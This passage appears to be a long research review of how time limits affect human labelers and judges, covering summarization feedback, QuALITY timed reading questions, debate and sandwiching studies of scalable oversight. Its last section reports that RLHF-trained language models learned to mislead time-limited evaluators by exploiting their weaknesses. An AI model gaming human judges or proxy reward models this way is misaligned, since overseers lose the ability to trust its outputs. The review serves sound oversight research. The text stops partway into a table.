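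*Facet-Aware Evaluation for Extractive Summarization* (2019) notes that the fourth sentence of many of these articles is "scroll down for video". When it is, the three sentences before it are often a good enough summary of the article, and similar sentences often appear later in the text. Those opening sentences may not be part of the article's body. If so, lead-3, which copies the first three sentences, was sometimes copying something close to an editor's own summary. For *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), freelance writers produced new summaries, spending an estimated 12 to 15 minutes on each article, and crowdworkers rated these much higher than the originals. *References Matter* (2025) compared the original summaries with ten newly written ones for each article. In all cases but one, the originals shared less wording with the new summaries than every summarization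 model's output did.

Ziegler and colleagues had read the preference for lead-3 as a sign of haste, but for news, labellers still preferred it under a process designed to prevent haste, and they had good reason to. For Reddit, haste remains a possible explanation. The preference disappeared there when the fast turnaround ended, but the worst of the human-written summaries were also gone, so either change could be responsible.

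### Everything that changed at once

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery of labels | Within about half an hour, during training | Large batches between training runs |
| Pay | Not reported | Hourly, whatever the output |
| Teaching | Written instructions and about 100 examples, through Scale AI | Paid training with feedback, chat room, video calls |
| Basis for keeping labelers | Mainly agreement with other trusted labelers | Speed and agreement with the researchers |
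| Choice | Best of four | One of two, on a 9-point scale |
| Before choosing | No written step | A written reading of each summary |
| Stated priorities | Usefulness, accuracy, clarity | Essence, then clarity, then accuracy |
| Reddit posts | Little filtering | Selected forums, human-written summaries of 24–48 tokens |
| Models | 774 million parameters | 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters |
| Start of training | With or without supervised training | After supervised training |

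The combined changes raised agreement between labelers and researchers from the equivalent of about 61% to between 73% and 77%, so none of the improvement can be attributed to time alone. Extra time may have contributed more than the total increase, because some of the other changes lowered agreement, such as the use of better models, whose summaries are harder to tell apart.

The two studies also differ mainly in turnaround, not in any recorded time per comparison. A labeler with a week to return a batch may still spend 90 seconds on each item. The longer turnaround did make room for quality control, because the team could check a batch's agreement rates and talk to labelers before training on it. The evidence that teaching labelers helped is stronger than the evidence that more time per comparison did, since labelers' agreement with the people who taught them rose, while their agreement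 with each other hardly did.

The team had its own website and a pool of trained labelers, so it could have tested the effect of time limits fairly cheaply by assigning them at random.

### Splitting a book into short judgments

Giving labelers more time stops being practical when the source is a novel. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues found in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) that labelers needed over 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to summarize it. The OpenAI team, which overlapped heavily with the 2020 team and used many of the same labelers, split the reading into pieces instead.

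A program divided each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model summarized each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarized the result. This process repeated, usually for three rounds above the original passages, until one summary covered the book. Labelers compared summaries at every level, but they judged each one only against the text the model had been given, so they didn't need to know the whole story. That text was a passage of the book at the lowest level and a series of other summaries at higher levels.

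Wu and colleagues also timed the work, which neither earlier study had reported doing. At the lowest level, a labeler spent about 2.5 minutes reading the passage and 1.5 minutes comparing two summaries. Labelers usually compared three summaries with each other, which gives three pairs for one reading. Each comparison should then have taken about 2.3 minutes, including reading time, but it took 1.8, perhaps because the three pairs overlap. The paper also reports 10 to 15 minutes for a set of three comparisons, far more than the 5.4 minutes expected at that rate, presumably because higher-level tasks involve more text.

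When a labeller reads a passage once and then compares three summaries of it in pairs, a misreading may make all three labels wrong, so the labels are less independent than labels from separate readings. They also carry less information, because three summaries can be ranked in only six ways. That is at most log₂6 ≈ 2.6 bits, while three unrelated comparisons could carry 3 bits.

Checking a whole book in pieces still takes about as long as reading it. Judging one pair of summaries for each of 200 passages, at four minutes a pair, takes over 13 hours. The team saved time by having labelers judge only a sample of pieces from many books, and the model applied what it learned to the rest. Training on only the opening passages of each book, plus the one summary that combined them, worked about as well as training on all levels of summary. In the hours people spent on 100,000 short tasks, the team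 could have collected whole-book summaries for at most 2,000 books.

Wu and colleagues had two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 in full and rate summaries of it. Over 5% of the best model's summaries got 6 out of 7 and over 15% got 5, but their average rating was well below that of human-written summaries. The two readers agreed on which of two model-written summaries was better nearly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for labelers in the Reddit training data. The book summaries may have been easier to tell apart, though, because they came from models of very different quality.

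Whole-book summaries also scored clearly lower than summaries at any single level. Labelers could judge each piece correctly while errors built up between pieces. A labeler who sees only a string of summaries cannot tell that one of them misreports the book, and labelers agreed with each other less when those input summaries were less coherent. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for another's hand, meaning for a dance. The model, working from that passage alone, summarized it as a marriage proposal. A labeler with the same few paragraphs might well have accepted this summary, however long they looked at it. Summaries can also miss what no single piece shows clearly, such as a resentment that builds up through details too minor for a chapter summary.

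Wu and colleagues considered letting labelers go back to the original text when the input was confusing. They decided against it because their models could not process that much text, and because it would have complicated the software and made the labelers' task harder. It would also have used up some of the time saved.

The project dealt with one surface cue, summary length, by changing the question. Labelers judged how well each summary used its length, as though a 100-token summary had a limit of 100 tokens and a 200-token summary a limit of 200. With that wording, length had no significant effect on their ratings. The length preference had persisted under the slower process of 2020, but it disappeared here without any sign that labelers took longer. The new wording may not be the only cause, because the texts were different from the Reddit posts.

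The project did not test whether labelers making short judgments would pick the same winners as labelers who had read the full book. The labelers who read the 40 books rated finished summaries, and no second group judged the same summaries piece by piece. Wu and colleagues thought training on whole-book judgments would probably have been infeasible with simple methods, and left it for others to try.

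## 2021–2022: reading questions answered in 45 seconds

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) set a fixed time for each judgment, which none of the summary studies did. It tested language models with multiple-choice questions about long texts, and used a 45-second limit to find questions that people couldn't answer by skimming. Workers chose the right answer about 48% of the time with the limit and about 91% of the time without it. Workers from the same pool did both tasks, and the questions have right answers, so this is more direct evidence about short limits than anything from the summary studies. But the question writers earned more for questions that timed workers got wrong, so the gap is probably larger than it would be for ordinary questions.

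### The timed and untimed tasks

The texts are 381 stories and articles, averaging 5,159 tokens. Most are science fiction from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and some are magazine journalism and other nonfiction. The New York University team hired 22 writers, most of them with degrees or work experience in literature or teaching. Two writers read each text in full, and each wrote ten questions about it with four answer options. One question is how a character called Meredith feels about the rest of her crew.

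Five workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then answered each question under a time limit. Each worker first read the question and the options, with no time limit and no access to the text. The worker then pressed a button to reveal the text and had 40 seconds to skim it or search it for keywords. After that, the text disappeared and the worker had 5 seconds to choose an answer. Unanswered questions counted as wrong. Each batch had ten questions on ten different texts, so workers couldn't become familiar with a text over several questions.

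In the untimed task, three to five workers read a whole text and answered all 20 questions about it, which took about 50–60 minutes. They also rated each question's quality. The gold label was the majority answer among these workers and the question's writer. The team kept 6,737 of 7,620 questions, dropping any that had no majority answer or that most readers found ambiguous or unanswerable.

Workers for both tasks came from the same group of 45, who had passed a reading test that 148 people took. Differences in skill therefore explain little of the gap between the timed and untimed scores.

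### How much text fits into 40 seconds

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English fiction at 260 words per minute and nonfiction at 238. The average text in the dataset has roughly 3,900 words, so for fiction:

words read = 260 × 40/60 ≈ 173

share of the text = 173/3,900 ≈ 4%

In 40 seconds, a reader at 320 words per minute, the top of the usual range for fiction, would cover between 5% and 6% of the text. Brysbaert also cites older estimates of 450 words per minute for skimming and 650 for scanning a page for a particular word. Those speeds would cover about 8% and 11%. Reading the whole text at an ordinary pace takes 15 minutes.

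Workers with 45 seconds had to guess which small part of the text to read. Keyword search helps a lot when the question contains a rare phrase, but much less when it is about the feelings of a character such as Meredith, because searching for her name finds every scene that mentions her.

The difference in time per question was smaller than it appears from these figures, because untimed workers read each text once and answered 20 questions about it. They spent 50–60 minutes on each set, or 2.5–3 minutes per question, including the quality ratings. Timed workers spent 11–12 minutes on ten questions, or about 70 seconds each, including time to read the question. Spending two to three times as long per question nearly doubled the share of right answers.

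### Scores with and without the timer

To measure human accuracy, Pang and colleagues gave 20 texts with 367 questions to new readers, who had no time limit and whose answers were not used to set the gold labels. Three people answered each question, and the team scored the majority answer. The questions that the majority of timed readers answered incorrectly make up 49.9% of the final dataset and form a subset called HARD.

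| | Timed | Untimed |
|---|---|---|
| One worker, on average | 48.2% | 91.2% |
| Majority, all questions | 50.1% | 93.5% |
| Majority, HARD questions | 0% by definition | 89.1% |
| Majority, the rest | 100% by definition | 97.0% |

The 91.2% is slightly flattering, because it comes from the original untimed workers, whose own votes helped set the gold labels.

The last two rows can't be used to measure the effect of time, because the questions were sorted by how the timed workers did on them. That sorting produced both the apparent 89-point gain in accuracy from extra time on HARD questions and the apparent three-point loss on the others.

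Luck also affects which questions count as HARD. If every question were equally difficult and each timed worker independently had a 48.2% chance of getting it right, fewer than three of the five workers would be right on 53% of questions, so about half the dataset would still count as HARD. The real questions do differ in difficulty, since untimed readers and language models also did worse on the HARD ones. But a second group of timed workers would almost certainly get many HARD questions right and miss some of the others.

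The untimed readers' ratings suggest that the two halves are fairly similar. They judged that 26.1% of HARD questions required at least a third of the text, compared with 21.7% of the rest, although they often disagreed about this. Individual readers also rated a slightly smaller share of HARD questions answerable and unambiguous (92.8%, against 95.1% of the others). *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) similarly reports that people tend to disagree about the right answers to test items selected because a language model fails on them. Some of the timed workers' failures were probably due to flaws in the questions.

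### Paid to defeat hurried readers

The way the team produced the questions distorts the overall gap, from 48% to 91%, although sorting them does not affect it because it covers both halves of the dataset. Writers earned $12.50 per text, plus $1.20 for each question that met three conditions: most untimed readers agreed with the writer's answer, most found the question clear, and most timed workers got it wrong. On average, 4.2 questions in ten earned the bonus, which made up nearly 30% of the writers' pay. Writers also got detailed feedback between rounds, and the team dropped two who produced too few suitable questions.

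These incentives lower the timed score, and discarding questions that untimed readers disagreed about raises the untimed score. An arbitrary set of questions about the same stories would probably show a smaller gap between the two, but nobody wrote one for comparison.

The timed workers' average accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, although the limit stayed at 45 seconds per question. Pang and colleagues think the workers developed better ways of searching. Removing weak workers may also have raised the average, and the questions may have changed. If practice was the main cause, a study of inexperienced raters could overstate how much a time limit lowers experienced raters' accuracy.

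Later datasets also used timed failure to screen questions. For *LongBench v2*, Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) had experts review questions about long documents. The median document was 54,000 words, which would take nearly four hours to read. A question went back to its writer if the reviewer answered it correctly within three minutes. Writers earned extra for questions that the reviewer couldn't solve within ten minutes and that at least two of three language models also got wrong. The reviewers scored 100% on the "easy" questions and 25.1% on the "hard" ones, where random guessing would give 25%. Bai and colleagues report that an OpenAI model beat the experts overall, 57.7% to 53.7%, but the experts' score partly reflects the screening.

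*ELAIPBench* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of questions about AI research papers, defines difficulty entirely by how an expert did on each question. A question is easy if the expert answered it correctly within 20 minutes, moderate if the expert was right but took longer, and hard if the expert was wrong. Human accuracy at the three levels is 100%, 100% and 0% by definition. The paper's introduction gives an overall human accuracy of 48.14% "within 20 minutes", but that figure includes 109 correct answers given after the limit. Experts answered only 85 of the 403 questions, or 21%, correctly in time.

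For comparison, *EgoSchema* (2023) measured human accuracy under several time limits but didn't select questions based on whether people failed them under time pressure. People answered five-option questions about three-minute video clips, scoring 67.0% with under one minute to answer, 68.0% with under three minutes, and 75.0% with no limit. The eight-point gap is much smaller than the one in QuALITY, but the datasets also differ in how much of the material people could cover. One minute is a third of a clip, while 40 seconds of ordinary reading covers about a twentieth of a QuALITY text. With roughly 100 questions for each timed condition and 180 for the untimed one, the eight-point gap has a standard error of about six points and could be mostly noise.

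### Effort and catch questions

Low effort is unlikely to explain the timed workers' poor scores. They earned $0.20 for each correct answer on top of $2.25 per batch, and the average bonus of $1.03 made up nearly a third of their pay. They also had instructions to guess if unsure.

One question in each batch was a "catch question", which the researchers wrote to be answerable in 45 seconds. It might ask who spoke a particular line, which a single keyword search would reveal. Workers got 83.8% of these questions right. The team planned to remove anyone who scored below 50% on them in a round, and only two people scored that low.

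The same workers, under the same time limit and in the same batches, scored 83.8% on catch questions, which had easy-to-find answers, and 48.2% on the real questions. Carelessness should have lowered both scores. The 83.8% slightly overstates how well workers found answers in the text, because some catch questions had three obviously unlikely options and hardly required reading it.

### What a well-chosen excerpt is worth

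In 2021 the best model that Pang and colleagues tested scored 55.4%, far below people. Later models have scored much higher. The top score on the *QuALITY* leaderboard, which the dataset's creators at NYU MLL last updated in September 2024, is 83.1%, and 77.3% on HARD questions. In *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (Laitenberger, Manning and Liu, 2025), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 91.2% when given the full text, about as well as one untimed worker. By 2026 researchers were using the dataset to test ways of compressing a model's memory of a text, as in *Cartridges++* (2026). In *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (2026), even a small open model scored about 71% before any compression.

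Laitenberger and colleagues also tested something close to skimming. A program picked out the pieces of text closest in meaning to the question, and GPT-4o saw only those. It scored 74.1% with up to 500 tokens, less than a tenth of an average text, and 86.4% with 2,000 tokens. A small, well-chosen part of the text is often enough, which suggests that much of the timed workers' difficulty was in finding that part. However, GPT-4o may have seen some of these stories in training.

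The answer options also contain clues to the correct answer. A 2021 model that saw only the questions and options scored 43.3%. It had trained on tens of thousands of similar questions, so a person without the text might not do as well. But some of the timed workers' 48.2% probably came from choosing whichever answer sounded most plausible.

### From four options to two outputs

A preference label usually involves two outputs, so guessing is right half the time instead of a quarter. To make a rough conversion, suppose a worker either knows the answer, with probability k, or guesses at random:

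0.482 = k + (1 − k)/4, so k ≈ 0.31

With two options, the same worker would be right 0.31 + 0.69/2 ≈ 65% of the time, and the untimed accuracy of 91.2% would become about 94%. The gap between timed and untimed accuracy would shrink from 43 points to 29 without any change in how much the workers know. This calculation assumes that workers either know the answer or guess at random, which is crude because people can often rule out some options without knowing the answer.

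Someone comparing two summaries of a long article has the same reading problem. They have to find the passages that support or contradict the summaries, and paying them for accuracy doesn't make 40 seconds long enough to read the article. They may be worse off than the QuALITY workers, who could study the question and options before the clock started and whose options averaged only 11 tokens.

QuALITY provides much less evidence about surface cues. The four options for each question are short and have no special formatting, so workers had little chance to favour length or layout. Copied wording doesn't help either, because always choosing the option that shares the most words with the text gives only 26.6% accuracy. Pang and colleagues also don't report whether timed workers who got a question wrong tended to choose the same wrong option. That would help to show whether the errors were random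 or came from a shared shortcut, which matters most for a reward model. QuALITY's questions each have a single right answer to check against, which many preference judgments lack. Later experiments kept that advantage by reusing these texts for debates and for testing models trained for human approval.

Checking labelers with test items can miss poor accuracy on the real questions. A labeling company that monitored the timed workers using only these catch questions would have seen 83.8% accuracy and had little reason to worry, even though the workers were getting more than half of the real questions wrong.

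## 2022–2024: debate judges with and without a timer

QuALITY used a 45-second limit to find hard questions. Researchers who study AI oversight put time limits on the same questions to learn whether people can supervise a system that knows more than they do. They need questions whose answers someone can still check. A reader who has no time to finish a story can stand in for the supervisor, because the story contains the answer but the reader doesn't have time to find it.

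*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses sandwiching, an approach Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 for studying a model whose ability falls between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers with the model's help, and the researchers use experts, or answers they already trust, only to score the result. Bowman and colleagues allowed five minutes per question, too little to read a QuALITY story, so participants had to rely on the model to find what they needed.

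A timer doesn't handicap everyone equally. Without the model's help, one of the five participants on the reading questions scored 89%, while the other four averaged 49%. Bowman and colleagues left that person out of the results because someone who can answer alone doesn't count as a non-expert. Including the score would have raised the unaided average to about 57%. They thought the participant was an unusually good speed-reader but could not rule out cheating.

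Much of this work tests debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018, hoping that lies would be harder to defend than to refute.

### One argument on each side, 90 seconds

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested a minimal version of debate with human-written arguments. Fourteen professional writers read QuALITY stories. For each question, they argued for one of two answers in up to 500 characters and supported it with one to three quotations ("snippets") of up to 250 characters each. They earned 50 cents when a judge chose a wrong answer they had defended and 10 cents when a judge chose a right one.

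The judges were 194 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. They could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked. Once they started the timer, they had 90 seconds with the whole story, either by itself, with the snippets, or with the snippets and arguments. Then everything disappeared and they had 30 seconds to choose an answer. Workers rotated through the three conditions and never judged the same question twice.

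The wrong answer was one that most of QuALITY's timed readers had picked, one that untimed readers had named as the best distractor, or both. Accuracy varied a little between these kinds of wrong answer.

| How the wrong answer qualified | Story alone | With snippets | With snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ways | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Fooled timed readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
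| Named by untimed readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Snippets raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points, even though half of them came from writers defending the wrong answer. With snippets, judges had less searching to do, and they could click on one to jump to its place in the story. Adding arguments lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points, which Parrish and colleagues treat as no clear effect.

The time limit could explain why the arguments didn't help. Two arguments and six snippets at full length come to roughly 420 words, which take over 90 seconds to read at an ordinary pace and leave no time for the story. But 21 of the 91 judges who answered a survey afterwards said they had chosen to ignore the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading.

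### Sixty, 90 or 120 seconds

Parrish and colleagues had already tried different limits on a smaller group of 55 pilot judges, with five judging each question. They began with 60 seconds. Several judges said this was too short to read the arguments, so in the second round the team raised the limit to 90 seconds for half the questions. In the third round, half the questions had 90 seconds and half had 120.

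Accuracy hardly changed with the time limit. According to the paper's discussion, limits between 60 and 120 seconds made "virtually no difference", and judges did slightly worse with 120 seconds than with 90. But the appendix describes a very small gain from the first increase in the limit, and reports that longer limits helped most clearly when judges had only the story. Both descriptions can be true if accuracy rose slightly and then fell back, or if it changed in different directions in different conditions.

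The comparison between 60 and 120 seconds is also weaker than it looks, because no round used both limits. By the third round, the judges had more practice, which added about four points in the main study, and the writers had received feedback on which arguments worked. Comparisons within a round are more reliable, but each changed the limit by only 30 seconds.

One interpretation is that lack of time didn't limit the judges' accuracy. In the main study, most finished within the 90 seconds allowed. The median time was 69 seconds with the story alone, 54 with snippets, and 57 with snippets and arguments. Judges who spent longer on average were no more accurate.

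The other interpretation is that every limit was so short that judges could only skim. At an ordinary pace, a judge could read about 5% of a 5,000-word story in 60 seconds and 10% in 120. Parrish and colleagues raise this possibility, but say that if it were true, they would have expected the effect to vary more between workers.

Finishing early also fits this interpretation, because the last 30 seconds of a 90-second limit may not seem worth using if a proper check takes 20 minutes. The pay also encouraged judges to move on, and lengthening the timer did not change that. Judges earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a right answer, so a judge who was right 70% of the time made 43 cents a question. At the 90 seconds per question that Parrish and colleagues assumed, spending another 30 seconds cost that judge about 14 cents in lost earnings. To make up for it, the extra time would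 have had to raise the chance of a right answer by 36 percentage points.

The second interpretation has more support, because QuALITY's untimed readers did much better than its timed ones. With the story alone, these judges answered 62.5% to 70.2% of questions correctly. QuALITY's 45-second result converts to roughly 65% with two options, so doubling the time also seems to have helped little there. Adding half a minute to a limit that is already far too short may have almost no effect, and a flat result over that range is weak evidence of what 10 or 20 minutes would do.

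### Longer arguments and more quotations

In the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues also measured the effects of two surface cues, argument length and number of snippets. Judges chose an answer 1.2 percentage points more often for every 10 extra words in its argument. Each extra snippet added 4.2 points when judges also saw arguments, and 2.8 points when they saw only snippets. The researchers compared these choices with those of judges who had only the story, so the effects don't simply reflect some answers being more plausible.

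These effects are small. The character cap kept arguments to about 80 words, so even a 40-word difference would shift choices by only five points. An extra snippet may also contain real evidence, so it is less clearly a surface cue than length is.

Arguments for right and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length. A judge who always chose the longer argument would therefore have been right about half the time, but the resulting labels would still have trained a reward model to score longer arguments higher.

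The study reports no comparison of the cues' strength under different time limits, so it doesn't link them to haste. In the follow-up, judges without a timer used a similar shortcut.

### Five minutes with the story

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a counter-argument on each side and gave judges a much longer time limit. To set the limit, they first ran a pilot that measured how long 32 freelance judges took. Each judge made two judgments without a timer or access to the story, then a third with access to the story for up to five minutes. In a survey after the pilot, several judges said they had chosen the option with the more detailed answers.

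The team kept the more accurate half of these judges. Their median times were 73 seconds for the first arguments, 56 for the counter-arguments and 117 with the story. A quarter of their final judgments took more than 195 seconds. The main experiment allowed five minutes for each of two judgments, so the limit should rarely have forced anyone to stop.

But giving people more time doesn't ensure that they read more. A typical judge with five minutes available used only two, enough to read about a tenth of a story. Two minutes was roughly the longest limit in the single-turn pilot.

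In the main experiment, judges could abstain. At first, the bonuses made abstaining worthwhile only for judges who were less than 60% sure of their answer. On the first judgment, judges with only snippets were right on 74.8% of questions and wrong on 17.1%, while those who also had arguments were right on 72.8% and wrong on 20.4%. On the second judgment, made with the counter-arguments and up to five more minutes, the two groups were right on 74.8% and 72.2% of questions, respectively. Neither the arguments nor the second judgment made a significant difference.

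If each abstention counts as half a right answer, first-judgment accuracy was 79% with snippets and 76% with arguments, roughly five to eight points higher than in the 90-second study. The longer limit may have helped, but Parrish and colleagues had also selected these judges for accuracy, which could account for the whole difference.

A stronger incentive to abstain had a clearer effect. When the bonuses favoured abstaining below 75% certainty, judges answered only 13% to 14% of questions incorrectly and abstained on 20% to 26%. The team therefore got fewer mistaken labels, but also fewer labels overall.

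Bowman and colleagues also gave participants five minutes, but they kept QuALITY's original four answer options and used a chat assistant instead of written arguments. Without the assistant, their four remaining participants scored 48.6%, almost the same as QuALITY's workers had scored in 45 seconds. This isn't good evidence that the extra four minutes were useless, because QuALITY's workers had passed a reading test and earned a bonus for right answers, while Bowman and colleagues paid by the hour without a bonus and had excluded their best reader.

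Accuracy rose to 76.8% with the assistant. The assistant alone scored 59.2%, or 66.9% when it reasoned step by step and the team selected the best of 20 attempts. Participants mostly used it to find passages. They asked for quotations or searched the story for unusual words in its replies, and then checked the text themselves.

The time limit may have led participants to check the assistant's answers less. On untimed exam questions, they averaged 10.9 turns of conversation and two restarts per question, often restarting to see whether the assistant would give the same answer again. On the timed reading questions, they averaged 6.3 turns and 0.1 restarts per question. Bowman and colleagues attribute much of this difference to the time limit, although the two kinds of question also call for different strategies.

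### Hiding the story and removing the timer

Later researchers hid the story from judges so that they would not know the answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges saw only the passages that debaters chose to quote. The debaters were people, most of them from New York University's debate team. Judges could question them, take as long as they liked and end the debate after any round.

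Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a comparison condition in which a single expert argued for an answer that was right half the time.

Michael and colleagues still wanted judges to economise on time and attention, so they scored them as follows:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge continued the debate. A judge who was 90% sure would gain from another round that raised their confidence by two percentage points. Judges were paid by the hour, so the score affected only their place on a leaderboard.

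Judges often stopped too early anyway. In 25% of the debates they got wrong, they had decided after a single round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, they stopped as soon as they changed their minds. Michael and colleagues suspect that the formula didn't account for the effort of judging another round. These percentages are based on only about 24 wrong judgments, and there is no matching figure for how often judges who stopped early were right. Judges also missed a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of their mistakes, and relied on superficial features of a debater's style in 13%.

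In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models and fixed the debate at three rounds, partly to prevent early stopping. The 21 judges earned $35 an hour, and the judging website, as described in the paper, had no countdown. The judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

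Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 judgments in over 1,000 hours of work, or about nine minutes each. Transcripts had at most 900 words, which take under four minutes to read. Judges also had to write an explanation and, in interactive sessions, wait up to a minute for each new round, so on average they spent less than nine minutes thinking. Unlike the judges limited to 90 seconds, though, they had time to read everything they were shown.

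With that much time, a poor choice of quotations by the debater defending the right answer replaced the judges' own lapses as the main cause of wrong decisions in debates. Poor quotations were a factor in 67% of wrong decisions, and inattention by the judge was a factor in 25%. None of the 16 judges who completed a survey said they usually decided after the first round.

### Timed and untimed judges compared

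| | What judges saw | Time | Options | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn debate | Story, snippets, arguments | 90 seconds | 2 | 68–72% |
| Two-turn debate | Story, snippets, arguments | 5 minutes per judgment | 2 | 76%, abstentions counted as half right |
| Chat assistant | Story, assistant | 5 minutes | 4 | 77% |
| Human debaters | Debate with quotations | Untimed, small penalty per round | 2 | 84% |
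| AI debaters | Debate with quotations | No countdown, three rounds | 2 | 88% |

Untimed judges who never had the story were more accurate than timed judges who had it in front of them. The whole difference can't be credited to time, because the untimed debates were also longer, gave each side more chances to respond, and in some cases let judges ask questions. The judges, debaters and selection of questions differed too. Michael and colleagues say their accuracy results are not comparable with those of the earlier debate studies.

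They also suggest that access to the story may have made the earlier debates less effective, because judges who could skim it may have paid less attention to the arguments. But judges seem to have learned little from skimming. Those who had only the story and 90 seconds answered 62.5% to 70.2% of questions correctly, not far above the 60% that Khan and colleagues' judges got right without the story.

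None of these studies gave one group of judges a short limit and another group unlimited time with the same debates. Such an experiment would separate the effect of the timer from the effect of hiding the story.

Pooling several people's answers gives some indication of whether their errors were random or shared. When Bowman and colleagues pooled the four unaided participants' answers, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose only from 48.6% to 50.0%. If all questions were equally hard and errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, a simple vote of four would be right about 62% of the time. Timed readers may therefore have tended to choose the same wrong answers, which QuALITY's writers had good reason to make tempting. A mix of easy and very hard questions could also explain the small gain, and the sample was only 100 questions.

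Khan and colleagues raised debate accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98% by pooling up to six judgments. Three judges with independent errors would together reach 96%, so these untimed judges seem to have shared few errors. But each judge read a separately generated debate, so a weak argument in one transcript did not mislead the others. Their errors might have been nearly as independent under a timer.

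### Human-judge studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have recorded time or shortened the material but have not isolated the effect of either. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study in which people questioned a language model before answering, reports a median of seven minutes per question and says this may have been too little. Many of the successful participants used targeted questions to catch the model contradicting itself, which takes several exchanges.

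Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, limited each debater to three turns of 100 words to hold judges' attention, so a whole debate takes two or three minutes to read. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy did not improve accuracy. The final figure is far below the 84% and 88% of the earlier untimed studies, but the difference can't be attributed to the shorter debates. These judges were deciding between claims about science and technology, and the team had arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic.

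*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) groups judgments by how long judges chose to take, though in a different task. Judges saw one document from the experiment's treatment group and one from its control group, and picked the one they thought a human had written. The fastest quarter of responses, all under 10.6 seconds, split almost evenly between the groups, while slower judges leaned toward the treatment documents. Random guessing would produce an even split, but so would a shared preference for some feature equally common in both groups. The split measures which group's writing seemed more human, so it doesn't establish that the slower judges were more accurate.

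## 2024: time-limited evaluators and models trained for approval

Training a language model on people's approval changes what it writes, so evaluators who judge its early outputs well may judge its later ones badly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affected evaluators' judgments. The evaluators had three minutes for each reading question or ten for each program, and they accepted many more wrong outputs from models after RLHF than before it. But nobody judged the same outputs without a time limit, and critics have since found flaws in the reading experiments that probably exaggerate the effect.

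### Correctness, judgment and the stand-in

Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities. True correctness, R*, is what the developer wants, either the right answer to a reading question or a program that passes every test. Human judgment, R^human, is whether a person with limited time thinks the output is correct. Asking people about every output during training would cost too much, so the model trains on R^train, an automatic stand-in for their judgment that is usually a reward model.

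Training directly raises only the stand-in's score. If the stand-in has picked up people's weaknesses, such as trust in confident arguments, the model can score higher without being right more often, and people may also approve of its answers more. Human approval isn't guaranteed to rise, because the model has no contact with the evaluators during training. An earlier summarization model trained to raise its ROUGE score produced barely readable text, which a person would reject at a glance. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether tricks learned against the stand-in would also work on people.

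For the reading task, Wen and colleagues took questions from QuALITY, the dataset whose timed workers had 45 seconds, and kept only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one for each. The model had to choose an answer and argue for it. They first trained Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, to imitate arguments from the debates that Michael and colleagues had run. They then trained it against two reward models in separate runs. They built a task-specific reward model from judgments that Khan and colleagues' judges had made without a time limit, and a general one from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots.

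The programs were solutions to problems from APPS, a set of coding challenges with an average of 34 tests per problem. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule instead. In a pilot, their programmers had often checked a program by running a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, so the rule gave a program full marks if it passed the two easiest tests for that problem. The rule's scores correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators. True correctness correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at only 0.49.

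### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

Wen and colleagues hired 35 evaluators for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. For the programming task, they hired 10 computer science or electronic engineering students who knew Python. They had tried out 45 people for the first task and 20 for the second, and dropped those who were careless, cheated or blindly agreed with the model. Each task had 250 questions, and evaluators judged the model's outputs from before and after training. They did not know which model had produced an output, and nobody saw the same question twice. Readers had the whole story next to the argument, and programmers could run their own tests. The study took about 150 hours of human work.

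Evaluators stated their confidence that the output was correct, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25. Anything above 50% counted as approval, so "unsure" counted as a rejection.

Readers earned $3 for a right judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers earned $9 for being right with full confidence, $4 for being right at 75%, $2 for answering "unsure" or being wrong at 75%, and $1 for being wrong with full confidence. Claiming full confidence therefore paid better on average even for a programmer with a 50% chance of being right, who would expect $5 from it and $3 from claiming 75%. Wen and colleagues deliberately skewed the payments to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the confidence figures as probabilities.

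### Evaluators before and after training

| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
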